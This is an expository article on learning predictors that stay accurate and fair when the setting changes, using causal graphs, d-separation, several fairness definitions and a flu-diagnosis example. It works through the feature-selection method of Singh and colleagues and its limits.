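# Learning predictors that stay accurate and fair in new settings, given a causal graph

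## Accuracy, fairness and causal graphs

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to fall ill, default on a loan or commit another offence. Hospitals, lenders and courts compute these scores with statistical models fitted to past records, often from a different place or period. The scores may then be less accurate. They may also become unfair, for instance by missing more illness among women than among men, even if the makers of the model checked for this before releasing it. Researchers in causal inference try to address both problems together. They draw a causal graph, which is a diagram of how the data come about, mark on it whatever may differ in the new setting, and work out which properties of the score will still hold there.

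The source is the setting that supplies the training data, and the target is the setting where the predictor is used. Y stands for the outcome to predict, A for the sensitive attribute (such as sex or race) that defines the groups across which fairness matters, X for the other features, and Ŷ for the prediction.

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs that a teledermatology service had collected in two American states. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on cases from that service and 12.86 percentage points on cases from Colombia.

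The usual test could not have caught this. Developers set aside a random part of their records, train the model on the rest, and count its errors on the part they set aside. Because both parts come from the same process, the test estimates how the model will do on more people from the source, and collecting more records only makes that estimate more precise. Developers cannot always test on the target instead, since it may be a future population. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the European Union, where migration has changed the non-native population within a few years. Sometimes the model itself causes the change. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of police who patrol the districts where a model predicts crime,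 and so record more crime there.

### Causal graphs

In a causal graph, each variable is a point, or node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first may directly affect the second. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption than an arrow, because it rules out a direct effect. A path is any route between nodes that follows the arrows, forwards or backwards. Every path is made up of three patterns, which differ in how they affect which variables carry information about each other.

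In a chain, one variable affects another through a third. *D-separation for applied researchers* (Hartwig, Feeney and Davies, 2025) gives the example nutrition → height → plays basketball. Childhood nutrition and playing basketball are correlated, but if height is the only link between them, nutrition doesn't help predict who plays among people of the same height.

A common cause also links two variables. Teenagers who play violent computer games may behave more aggressively because a genetic predisposition leads to both: games ← predisposition → aggression. Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016) consider this explanation, among others, in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*. The link would disappear among teenagers with the same predisposition. If nobody has measured the predisposition, the graph leaves it out and represents the unobserved common cause with a two-headed arrow,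 games ↔ aggression.

A collider, where two arrows meet head to head as in sex → height ← nutrition, behaves in the opposite way. Two causes of the same thing can be unrelated, so this path creates no association between sex and nutrition if we don't select on height. Among tall people, however, women are more likely than men to have been well nourished, because undernourished women are rarely tall. Hartwig and colleagues give a simpler example with two fair coins. The tosses are independent, but if we consider only the cases with exactly one head, the result of one coin determines the other. Selecting on a consequence of the collider can also create an association. For example, sex and nutrition become associated among basketball players, who tend to be tall.

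D-separation combines these patterns into one rule. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. If Z blocks every path between U and V, then Z d-separates them, and U and V are independent given Z in any data that the graph correctly describes, written U ⊥ V | Z. Faithfulness is the separate, converse assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. It fails when, for example, two effects along different paths cancel exactly.

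All this assumes that the graph is correct. Hartwig and colleagues stress that the rules only interpret the graph someone has drawn, and that its correctness is almost always debatable. A guarantee derived by d-separation can therefore fail if the graph is wrong.

### The setting variable and four kinds of change

Mooij and colleagues represent several places in one graph by pooling their records into a single table and adding a column for where each record came from. That column becomes a node like any other, the setting variable C, with C = 0 for the source and C = 1 for the target. (They call it a context variable; Schrouff and colleagues call it the environment and write S.) A randomised drug trial is the simplest example. We can treat the drug and placebo records as one dataset and ask whether the outcome depends on C, instead of comparing two separate datasets.

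The construction usually also assumes that no variable in the system causes C, and that C shares no unobserved cause with the system. The first assumption is often easy to defend, but it fails when C is a treatment that a doctor chooses after seeing test results. The second is harder to defend outside an experiment. For example, if C is the type of hospital in a town, and the town's unobserved prosperity affects both C and residents' health, the graph needs a two-headed arrow between C and health.

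An arrow from C to a variable means that the mechanism producing the variable may change between settings, by any amount. Without such an arrow the mechanism stays put: the distribution of V given its direct causes is the same for C = 0 and C = 1. Schrouff and colleagues read the kinds of change directly off these arrows:

- C → A is a group-mix shift. The target has, for example, a larger share of older patients.
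- C → X is a covariate shift. The target clinic photographs skin with a different camera.
- C → Y is a label shift. The disease is more common in the target for reasons that its causes in the graph do not capture, or the clinic there diagnoses it differently.
- Several arrows at once make a compound shift. A new imaging device can alter the pictures and also, by being cheaper, alter who gets photographed and how ill they are.

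Much of the literature gives the terms "covariate shift" and "label shift" narrower meanings. For Barrainkua and colleagues, covariate shift requires that P(Y | X, A) stay the same, and label shift requires that P(X | Y, A) stay the same. Suppose a disease causes a visible rash, so that Y → X, and the camera changes, which the graph represents as an arrow from C to X. The new camera changes how a given disease looks, which in general also changes the probability of disease given a picture, P(Y | X, A), so this is not covariate shift in the narrower sense. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) uses the same vocabulary for differences between groups, where covariate shift means that the groups differ in X while Y ⊥ A | X.

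The direction of the arrows among A, X and Y therefore matters as much as the arrows out of C. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) sorts earlier methods by what they hold constant across settings: the distribution of the features, of the features given the outcome, or of the outcome given the features. Each graph implies different independences, so a method that always imposes the same constraint fails under some shifts. This is consistent with a finding the paper cites, that no such method reliably beats ordinary training.

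### Five definitions of fairness

In an invented example with 200 patients in two groups, a model gives each patient a score R of 0.8 or 0.2 and flags those who score 0.8 for extra care. Ŷ = 1 means the patient is flagged, and Y = 1 means the patient is ill.

| Group | Flagged, ill | Flagged, well | Not flagged, ill | Not flagged, well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| b | 16 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

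The model is right about 80 patients in every 100 in both groups. A comparison of accuracy alone would show nothing amiss.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

Here the rates are 50% and 20%, so the definition is not met. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to this definition. First, a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, provided it accepts the same percentage of each group. Second, the definition can rule out perfect predictions. A model that flagged all the ill patients in the table and nobody else would flag 50 in group a and 32 in group b.

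Their alternative, equalized odds, compares only people with the same outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Among people who are ill (y = 1), the model flags 40 of 50 in group a (80%) and 16 of 32 in group b (50%). Among people who are well (y = 0), it flags 10 of 50 in group a (20%) and 4 of 68 in group b (about 6%). The rates differ between the groups in both cases, so the model fails both conditions of equalized odds. Equal opportunity, as Hardt and colleagues define it, requires only equal true positive rates, the condition for y = 1. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds and equal opportunity.

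Calibration within groups requires that a score mean what it appears to mean in each group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b) = r.

Among patients who score 0.8, 40 of 50 in group a and 16 of 20 in group b are ill, which is 80% in both groups. Among those who score 0.2, 10 of 50 in group a and 16 of 80 in group b are ill, which is 20% in both. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it misses half of the ill patients in group b because they score 0.2.

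Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that if a score is calibrated in two groups, the ill can have the same average score in both groups, and the well likewise, only if the groups are ill equally often or prediction is perfect. Let p be a group's rate of illness, m₁ the average score of its ill members and m₀ that of its well members. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so p = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀, which rearranges to p(1 − m₁) = (1 − p)m₀. If two groups share m₁ and m₀, they must therefore share p as well, unless prediction is perfect (m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0). The dispute over COMPAS, a score for predicting reoffending, was about this conflict. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) resolves it in favour of calibration, which it treats as central to risk scores. It rejects the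 demand that scores have the same distribution in both groups given the outcome, since a score can violate this demand while being calibrated and ranking patients equally well in each group.

Counterfactual fairness, from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues' *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), concerns individuals. The prediction for a person should have the same distribution as it would have had if the person had belonged to another group:

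P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a).

The square brackets mark the value we set A to. We can't determine from a table of counts what would have happened to people had they belonged to a different group, because the table covers only what happened to them in their own group. We need a causal model. We infer the unobserved background factors from a person's data, then switch A and recompute everything downstream of it, including the prediction.

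Kusner and colleagues illustrate the definition with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. People of a certain race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer who sets prices by colour alone therefore overcharges people of that race, even without using race as a predictor. In a linear model, adding race to the predictors removes the unfairness because colour is a collider (race → colour ← aggression). A red car is weaker evidence of aggression in someone whose group likes red cars anyway, and the insurer can adjust for this only by knowing the person's race. A simpler way to satisfy the definition is to use only variables that are not downstream of A.

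When the setting changes, a model can move closer to meeting one of these definitions and further from meeting another. Suppose that clinics in the target setting record only half of the illness in group b, at random, and that nothing else differs. Then 8 of group b's 20 flagged patients are recorded as ill, as are 8 of its other 80. The flag rate is still 20% and the true positive rate is still 50%. The false positive rate rises from 6% to 14%, closer to group a's 20%, so the model looks somewhat fairer by equalized odds. But it is now poorly calibrated for group b, since only 40% of patients with a score of 0.8 are recorded as ill.

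### The learning problem

Singh and colleagues state the task as follows. Let S be the chosen features, a subset of X and A, and let f be a predictor that uses them. Find the f that minimises

P(f(S) ≠ Y | C = 1), subject to G(f, C = 1) ≤ ε.

G measures unfairness, and ε is the most we will tolerate. For demographic parity, G is |P(f(S) = 1 | A = a, C = 1) − P(f(S) = 1 | A = b, C = 1)|. For equalized odds, there are two such differences, one for each value of Y. Error and unfairness both refer to the target, but we have outcomes only from the source. At best, we also have target records without outcomes. The target need not exist. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) defines the fairest model as the one that would classify best on possibly hypothetical data with every unfair causal pathway removed.

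Without further assumptions, the problem has no solution. Two possible target settings could have identical features, while everyone who is ill in one is well in the other. The available data would fit both equally well, and any predictor's error rates in the two would add up to 100%. Singh and colleagues rely here on impossibility results that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010.

They add an example in which accuracy carries over and fairness does not. Let A be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let

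X = A + γ·C·A + noise, Y = X + A + noise.

In the source, C is 0, so γ has no effect. In the target, X is higher by γ for group 1 only. Y depends on X and A in the same way in both settings, so X + A is the most accurate prediction in both. Suppose we also require demographic parity, here meaning equal average predictions in the two groups. For a linear predictor β₀ + β₁X + β₂A, the gap between the groups is |β₁ + β₂| in the source and |β₁ + β₁γ + β₂| in the target. The best linear predictor with no gap in the source is 1 + X − A, and its gap in the target is γ (taking γ as positive). Source data do not depend on γ, so collecting more of them would not help to predict this gap. Target records without outcomes would be enough to measure it, because demographic parity does not involve Y, but they would not generally be enough for equalized odds.

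Some assumption must therefore restrict how the target can differ, and a causal graph can express it. The modeller must know which mechanisms may change and which will not, but need not know how large the changes will be. Singh and colleagues then search for features for which d-separation implies that neither the error given those features nor the unfairness depends on C.

### Two meanings of "stable"

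Here, a stable predictor is one that stays accurate, fair or both in every setting the graph allows. The word has an older meaning in learning theory. Huang and Vishnoi (2019), in *Stable and Fair Classification*, call a training algorithm uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the loss on any case by at most a small amount β. They started from a finding by Friedler and colleagues that the measured fairness of some "fair" classifiers varied a good deal with the random division of one dataset into training and test parts. For one method and the attribute sex, the standard deviation of measured fairness was 4.1%. Huang and Vishnoi added a penalty on complicated classifiers, proved that β then shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N training examples, and reduced the standard deviation to about 1%.

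Stability is useful, but it doesn't protect against a change of setting. Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem, which *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) presents for the removal of one example, bounds how far the error on new cases can exceed the error on the training data when both come from the same distribution. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same predictor is perfectly stable (β = 0), because removing an example changes nothing. Yet that predictor may be accurate in one hospital and useless in another.

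In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) draw the same distinction. They fix the predictor and vary the population. If a model gives positive predictions to 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, and group 1 makes up a share π of the population, the overall positive rate is 0.8 − 0.4π. This rate falls from 80% to 40% as π goes from 0 to 1, and that 40-point drop is the demographic parity gap. The overall rate stays constant as π varies exactly when demographic parity holds. The calculation assumes that only the mix of groups changes, meaning C affects only A. It may not hold if the shift is a new camera or a new way of recording illness, which can change the data within each group.

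## Flu diagnosis and the choice of features that keep both properties

Singh and colleagues introduce their method with a simplified diagnosis task. A health service wants to predict who has flu (Y), so that it can direct scarce testing kits and consultations. For each person, it knows the risk of exposure to the virus (R), the age group (A, child or adult) and the body temperature (T). It has records from one site and will use the predictor at several others. It also wants the predictor to satisfy equalized odds across age groups.

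The causal graph has these arrows:

- A → Y and R → Y. Age and exposure affect the chance of flu.
- Y → T and A → T. Flu affects temperature, and so does age.
- C → A. The sites have different shares of children.
- C → T. Clinicians take temperatures at some sites, and patients report their own at others.

The example's simulation also includes small effects of age on exposure (A → R) and of exposure on temperature (R → T). Unless noted, these two arrows don't change the conclusions that follow.

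### Features that keep the predictor accurate

The first assumption is that the chosen features S make the outcome independent of the setting:

C ⊥ Y | S.

S is then a separating set, and people with the same values of S have flu equally often in the source and the target. In the flu example, S = {A, R} is a separating set. Every path from C starts with an arrow into A or T. The only arrow into A is C → A, so a path through A leaves it by an outgoing arrow. A is therefore not a collider, and including it in S blocks the path. No arrow leaves T, so a path through T has two arrows pointing into T. T is therefore a collider, and leaving it out of S blocks the path.

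Adding T to S opens the path C → T ← Y. In a hypothetical group of children with the same exposure risk, half have flu. At the source, clinicians find a fever in 80% of those with flu and 10% of those without, so 89% of the feverish children have flu. At the target, parents report a fever in 50% of those with flu and 30% of those without, so only 62.5% of the children reported as feverish have flu. A predictor trained with T at the source will therefore greatly overestimate the chance of flu in these feverish children at the target. A predictor that uses only age and exposure gives all the children in the group a 50% chance of flu at both sites, which is less informative but correct.

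Researchers were dropping features to keep accuracy before the work on fairness. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) use data from several source settings and no causal graph. For each subset S of the features, they regress Y on S and test whether the errors have the same distribution in every source. Among the subsets that pass, they choose the one that predicts best on held-out data. They prove that a predictor built on such a subset has the smallest worst-case squared error over all targets in which P(Y | S) stays the same.

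They also worked through a case in which the advantage holds on average. Y has some causes X and one effect Z = γY + noise, where the coefficient γ varies around zero from setting to setting. On average over new settings, pooling all the sources and regressing Y on both X and Z never does better than using X alone. If γ varies around some other value, including Z can help as long as γ doesn't vary much.

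The direct causes of Y form an invariant set if the mechanism that produces Y stays the same in every setting. An invariant set can also include other features. For example, if every site measured temperature the same way, the arrow C → T would disappear and the service could use T, even though temperature is an effect of flu.

In *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017) split the error from using a feature set S into two parts. Transfer bias is the difference between the best target prediction from S and the prediction from S learned in the source. Incomplete-information bias is the difference between the best target prediction from all the features and the best one from S. A separating set has no transfer bias, but it may leave out useful information. Using every feature removes incomplete-information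 bias, but the transfer bias then has no upper limit, however many source records there are.

### Features that keep fairness measurable

A separating set says nothing about how the predictor treats the groups. Singh and colleagues therefore add a second assumption, which depends on the definition of fairness:

- for demographic parity, C ⊥ S | A
- for equalized odds, C ⊥ S | Y, A
- for equal true positive rates, C ⊥ S | Y = 1, A
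- for equal true negative rates, C ⊥ S | Y = 0, A.

(According to Barrainkua and colleagues, an earlier version of the method had one condition for all definitions.) The prediction f(S) is a function of S, so anything that makes S independent of C makes f(S) independent of C as well. For equalized odds,

P(f(S) = 1 | Y = y, A = a, C = 1) = P(f(S) = 1 | Y = y, A = a, C = 0).

The gap between the groups in the target therefore equals the gap in the source, where we can measure it. That gap may still be large. The assumption only ensures that if training reduces the gap in the source, it also reduces the gap in the target.

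For S = {A, R}, the condition for demographic parity reduces to C ⊥ R | A because A is already known. This holds because, as before, A blocks every path that starts with C → A, and T blocks every path that starts with C → T. For equalized odds we also condition on Y, a collider between A and R. This opens the link A → Y ← R, but a path from C can reach that link only through A, which is still known, so the condition for equalized odds also holds.

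Temperature also fails the second assumption, because the arrow C → T is a direct effect and conditioning on other variables cannot block it. In the invented example, a predictor that flags every child with a fever finds 80% of the flu cases at the source and 50% at the target, and its false alarm rate rises from 10% to 30%. If adults' readings change by a different amount, the gap between the age groups changes too.

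The last two conditions are harder to check because they refer to one value of Y, while d-separation concerns whole variables. Singh and colleagues note that the modeller would need a separate graph for people who have the disease, or for people who don't, and would have to assume faithfulness for that graph.

When A is one of the chosen features, this extra work gains little. Under the demographic parity version of the assumptions,

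P(S, Y | A, C) = P(S | A, C) · P(Y | S, C),

and neither factor on the right depends on C. So within each group, the chosen features and the outcome have the same joint distribution in both settings. Bayes' rule leads from each of the other three versions to the same conclusion, provided that no combination of feature values makes either outcome certain. In the flu example, exposure and flu are distributed among children in the same way at every site, and likewise among adults. The sites may differ in how many children they have, and in how they take temperatures, which the predictor ignores.

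### The search

The algorithm needs a causal graph, labelled records from the source and a definition of fairness.

1. For every subset of the features, train a classifier on the source without any fairness constraint, and measure its error on held-out source records.
2. Sort the subsets from the lowest error to the highest.
3. Go down the list and use d-separation to check both assumptions for each subset. Stop at the first subset that passes.
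4. Train a classifier on that subset with the fairness constraint, using source records.
5. If no subset passes, return no solution.

Magliacane and colleagues had used the same ranked search for accuracy alone, and their method also abstains if it finds no separating set. Singh and colleagues add the fairness check and the constrained training.

The flu example has three features, which form eight subsets. The four that contain T fail because T opens the path from C to Y. The empty set and {R} fail because they leave C → A → Y open. That leaves {A} and {A, R}. The search will normally reach {A, R} first because exposure helps predict flu.

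The number of subsets doubles with each additional feature, so thirty features give about a billion. Singh and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid checking them all. One is to first run an ordinary feature-selection method, such as the lasso, which sets the coefficients of unhelpful features in a linear model to zero. The other is to start with the direct causes of Y, which satisfy the first assumption in the graphs they consider, and remove some until the second also holds. Each removal requires rechecking the first assumption, because removing a feature can violate it. In the flu example, dropping A from {A, R} would reopen the path through A.

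The ranking uses errors from unconstrained training, but the final classifier has to meet the constraint. The constraint can change which subset is best, for instance if the top-ranked subset gets much of its accuracy from treating the groups differently. Source error is also a debatable way to choose among predictors meant for unknown targets. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) instead estimates the worst-case error of each invariant predictor and picks the predictor with the lowest, though it considers only accuracy.

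### Adjusting to a target without outcomes

The search above minimises the error in the source, while the original aim was to minimise it in the target. If the service also has target records that show S but not Y, it can estimate the target error exactly, given enough data. The target error is an average over the feature values s that occur there:

P(f(S) ≠ Y | C = 1) = Σ P(s | C = 1) · P(f(s) ≠ Y | s, C = 1).

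By the first assumption, the error rate among people with features s is the same in both settings, so we can replace C = 1 with C = 0 in the second factor. Multiplying and dividing by P(s | C = 0) then gives

P(f(S) ≠ Y | C = 1) = Σ P(s | C = 0) · w(s) · P(f(s) ≠ Y | s, C = 0),

where w(s) = P(s | C = 1) / P(s | C = 0).

Every term on the right except the weight w(s) comes from labelled source records. Training multiplies each source error by w(s), so that the weighted source data resemble the target. The fairness constraint needs no weights because, under the second assumption, it is the same in both settings.

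We can estimate the weights by pooling the records from both settings, ignoring the outcomes, and training a classifier to predict which setting a record came from. If the classifier gives a record probability q of coming from the target, the record's weight is q/(1 − q) times the ratio of source records to target records.

Suppose children make up half the people at the source and 90% at the target. In the flu example, exposure has the same distribution within each age group at both sites, so the weight depends only on age. It is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for children and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for adults. If a predictor is wrong about 20% of children and 10% of adults, its error is 15% at the source and 0.5 × 1.8 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.2 × 10% = 19% at the target. The service wouldn't need individual target records here, only the share of children at the target.

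Singh and colleagues call the first assumption "invariance of classification error". In this example the assumption holds and the error for people with given features stays the same, but the overall error changes. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* draws the same distinction for data that cover only a selected part of a population. The best possible model for the selected part is also the best for the whole population if its features d-separate selection from Y, but its average performance generally differs between the two.

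Weights matter more under a fairness constraint. Without one, a sufficiently flexible predictor makes the best guess for each combination of features, regardless of how many people share it. Under equalized odds, the guesses for one group constrain the guesses for the other. If the service must accept extra errors among either children or adults to close the gap in error rates, the choice that adds fewer errors overall depends on how many of each there are.

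Reweighting cannot fix a predictor that uses temperature. Its usual form uses all the features and assumes that P(Y | T, R, A) stays the same, which is false here. Reweighting also fails if some kinds of people appear only in the target, because the source has no records of them to reweight. Barrainkua and colleagues consider such gaps common in practice.

If the service has no target records, it must omit the weights and minimise source error under the constraint. Singh and colleagues justify this with a theorem about the worst possible target.

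### The variant for counterfactual fairness

For counterfactual fairness, Singh and colleagues keep the first assumption and replace the second by requiring that the chosen features exclude A and everything downstream of it. They then search the remaining features for a separating set, and training needs no fairness constraint.

In the flu example, this search finds no suitable feature set. Even if age had no effect on exposure, R would be the only permitted feature, and R leaves the path C → A → Y open. The same path exists whenever the group mix changes and the sensitive attribute affects the outcome. The only way to block it is to use A or a variable between A and Y, but the requirement rules out both. {R} would pass if the sites differed only in how they took temperatures and age did not affect exposure.

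This is also a strict version of counterfactual fairness. Other versions limit the effect of A only along particular paths, and Singh and colleagues leave these to later work.

### The simulation

To test the method, Singh and colleagues generated data from these equations, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability:

A = 1 with probability σ(0.2γC + u₁)

R = −0.1A + u₂ + noise

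Y = 1 with probability σ(−0.8A + 0.8R + u₃)

T = 0.8Y + 0.1R − 0.8A + u₄ + extra noise that grows with 0.2γC.

The u terms represent random variation between people. The terms with γ are zero in the source, where the two groups are about equally large. In the target, γ sets the size of the shift and ranges from 0 to 15. At γ = 15, about 94% of people belong to the disadvantaged group (A = 1), and temperature is a much noisier sign of flu. The researchers simulated 50 pairs of source and target datasets with 2,000 records each, and reported medians over the 50 runs.

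They compared five classifiers, all logistic regressions:

- Standard uses all three features.
- CausalDA uses only A and R, as earlier causal methods would.
- OTDA transforms the source features to resemble the target features at the lowest total cost, and trains on the result. It is the only one that uses target records in training.
- Standard+FairLearn uses all three features and adds an equalized odds constraint. FairLearn is an algorithm that turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary classification problems with weighted errors.
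- CausalDA+FairLearn, the proposed method, uses A and R with the same constraint.

At γ = 15, CausalDA was considerably more accurate than Standard but also very unfair. Adding the constraint removed most of the unfairness and reduced accuracy only slightly. Results were similar with demographic parity as the constraint.

Adapting for accuracy alone made the predictor less fair, which Singh and colleagues call surprising. A possible reason can be found in the equations. Without temperature, the most accurate rule is to predict flu whenever the exposure score R is greater than A, so the threshold is 0 for people with A = 0 and 1 for people with A = 1. This rule detects roughly two thirds of the flu cases in the first group and one third in the second. The shift doesn't affect how A, R and Y are related, so this gap is the same for every γ. The standard classifier is probably less unfair at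 large shifts because the noise in T makes its predictions more random for both groups.

Part of the reported unfairness comes from how the researchers measured it. They compared each group's rate with the rate for everyone who has the same outcome, and took the largest difference. For two groups, this equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the larger group's share of those people. A gap of 30 percentage points counts as 15 if the groups are equally large, and as about 28 if one group makes up 94%. CausalDA's unfairness can therefore appear to grow with the shift even if its error rates in each group do not change. Comparisons between methods on the same target are less affected.

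At a small shift, γ = 1.67, the proposed method was still fair but less accurate than it could have been. It discarded temperature, which was still almost as informative as in the source, because the arrow C → T allows a change of any size. Magliacane and colleagues saw the same problem in their simulations, where dropping features seemed to do worse than ordinary feature selection when the target closely resembled the source. Singh and colleagues conclude that the choice of method should depend on how large a shift one expects.

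Large shifts may be less common in real data than in simulations. *When Shift Happens* (2025) cites benchmarks on real tabular data in which ordinary learners consistently matched or beat several methods designed for changing distributions. Those methods penalise differences between source settings or protect the worst-off group. None selects features with a graph, so the benchmarks are only indirect evidence about the method here.

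In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues compared their method with anchor regression, which uses several sources and discourages prediction errors that vary with the setting. They changed the equation for T so that the shift moved the average temperature, as anchor regression assumes. They trained on sources with γ = 0, 2 and 4, and tested on targets with γ up to 9. Anchor regression stayed accurate under large shifts but was less fair than their method.

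In all these experiments the graph was correct, because the researchers generated the data from it. The simulations therefore don't test how well the method works when the graph is wrong.

### Why the assumptions are hard to test

The first assumption and three of the four versions of the second involve Y, so testing them directly would require outcomes from the target, which the service doesn't have. Suppose a more infectious strain is circulating at the target site, so people with the same age and exposure score catch flu more often. This adds an arrow C → Y. The target's records of age and exposure could still look exactly like the source's, so the service couldn't detect the change from them. Singh and colleagues compare these assumptions to the assumption of no unmeasured confounding in causal studies, which also rests on background knowledge.

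Demographic parity is the exception, since C ⊥ S | A involves only features. With unlabelled target records, the service could check whether exposure among children has the same distribution at both sites. The check is also useful for equalized odds, because the flu graph implies this independence. If the check fails, the graph is wrong, but the graph may still be wrong about Y even if the check passes.

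With several sources, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues can test whether P(Y | S) is the same across them, but they stress that its invariance in the target remains an assumption.

Magliacane and colleagues found that the data can sometimes identify a separating set even when the graph is unknown. In their example, the task is to predict one blood measurement, X₂, from two others, X₁ and X₃, in mice that have received a drug. The untreated mice vary among themselves in a second respect, C₂, such as the dose of another drug. Suppose that in the untreated mice C₂ is related to X₂, but not once X₁ is known, and that C₂ is unrelated to X₃ once X₂ is known. Then {X₁} is a separating set in every graph that fits these facts and the method's other assumptions.

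Those other assumptions are strong. The new drug must not act directly on X₂, and independences that involve X₂ in the source must also hold in the target. The method draws such conclusions with an automatic theorem prover, which could handle about seven variables on a laptop. On 1,000 small datasets from real mice with single genes switched off, the method abstained in 170 cases and did about as well as ordinary feature selection in the rest. It does not check for fairness.

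Others have tried to reduce how much of the graph the modeller must know. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) requires only a graph over clusters of variables, which is easier to estimate than a graph over individual variables. The method trains a predictor to limit the worst unfairness across the adjustments that such a graph leaves possible. It uses a causal definition of fairness and does not address a change of setting.

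Singh and colleagues advise modellers to draw the graph conservatively, assuming an independence only if there is good evidence for it. Each extra arrow can only reduce the number of subsets that pass, so if modellers include an unnecessary one, the search may return no solution. But a missing arrow can lead it to return an unfair predictor. Barrainkua and colleagues object that the assumptions rarely hold in real applications, and that in most cases causal methods of this kind produce trivial predictors or solutions without guarantees.

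## Which changes the guarantee covers

The search described above accepts a feature set S only if it meets an accuracy assumption (C ⊥ Y | S) and a fairness assumption (for demographic parity, C ⊥ S | A). Models small enough to solve by hand show what each assumption achieves alone and how few changes satisfy both.

### One property without the other

The linear example that Singh and colleagues use to show that the general problem has no solution satisfies the accuracy assumption but not the fairness assumption. Its equations are

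X = A + γ·C·A + noise, Y = X + A + noise,

where the groups A = 0 and A = 1 are equally large and each noise term has variance 1. The most accurate rule, X + A, has a mean squared error of 1 in every setting. For 1 + X − A, the best linear rule with no gap in the source, the error for a given person is 2A − 1 plus noise, so the mean squared error is 2, whatever the value of γ. But the rule's gap in the target is γ. Someone who monitored only the error would see no change while the gap grew without limit.

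Closing the gap in the target requires a coefficient of −(1 + γ) on A. The best linear rule of this kind is 1 + γ/2 + X − (1 + γ)A, with a mean squared error of 1 + (1 + γ/2)², which is 5 when γ = 2. In that target, the rule from the source still has an error of 2, but its gap is also 2.

The algorithm returns no solution because none of the four possible feature sets passes both checks. The set {X, A} fails the fairness check because C acts directly on X. The empty set and {A} leave the path C → X → Y open. The set {X} blocks that path, but X is also a collider between C and A, so including it links C to A, and through A to Y. With target records that lacked outcomes, one could still estimate γ and calculate the fair rule for the target, because Y still depends on X and A in the same way. The two assumptions are sufficient but not necessary for a solution in that situation.

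Singh and colleagues call γ a group-specific measurement error, but in their equations Y depends on the shifted X. If X were income, members of group 1 would really have more of it in the target, and Y would change accordingly. If γ were a measurement error, Y would depend on the true X, and the rule X + A would overestimate Y by γ for group 1, so accuracy would fail as well.

Fairness can also carry over without accuracy. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers targets in which the outcome becomes more or less common within a group, but the distribution of features among people with each outcome stays the same. Suppose a rule flags 80% of ill people and 10% of well people in both groups, and 20% of each group is ill. If illness in one group rises to 50%, the rule still satisfies equalized odds. But a flagged person in that group is now ill with probability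 89% instead of 67%, so the accuracy assumption fails. The rule also no longer satisfies demographic parity, because it flags 45% of that group and 24% of the other.

### What both assumptions allow together

Suppose that A is one of the chosen features, and let R stand for the others. As noted earlier, the two assumptions then generally require the features and the outcome to have the same joint distribution within each group in every setting:

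C ⊥ (R, Y) | A.

For demographic parity, this follows from the contraction rule, which *Introduction to Machine Learning* lists among the basic properties of conditional independence.

For equalized odds, the fairness assumption is C ⊥ R | Y, A. The same conclusion now follows from the intersection property, which is not valid for every distribution. It holds if the density is strictly positive, as *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (2014) notes. Here that means that every combination of group, features and outcome can occur. Bayes' rule shows why the property works. For people in group a with features r,

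P(Y = 1 | r, a, C) / P(Y = 0 | r, a, C) = [P(r | Y = 1, a, C) / P(r | Y = 0, a, C)] × [P(Y = 1 | a, C) / P(Y = 0 | a, C)].

The accuracy assumption fixes the left side, and the fairness assumption fixes the first ratio on the right. The last ratio therefore cannot change either, so the outcome is equally common in group a in both settings.

The argument fails if the features reveal the outcome exactly. If R is a perfect test for the disease, R and Y determine each other, so both assumptions hold trivially and the disease can become more common by any amount. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) uses exact dependence of this kind to construct failures of the property. This exception does little harm, because a perfect test satisfies equalized odds however common the disease is. The argument only requires that some feature values in each group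 leave the outcome uncertain, which is weaker than full positivity.

Equal true positive rates also require that everyone has some chance of being ill. If some feature values occur only among well people, people with those values can become more numerous in a group without violating either assumption.

Apart from such exceptions, the guarantee covers changes in the groups' shares of the population and in variables that the predictor ignores. In the flu example, the guarantee does not apply if children at the target attend more crowded schools and are more exposed to the virus, even when exposure leads to flu exactly as before.

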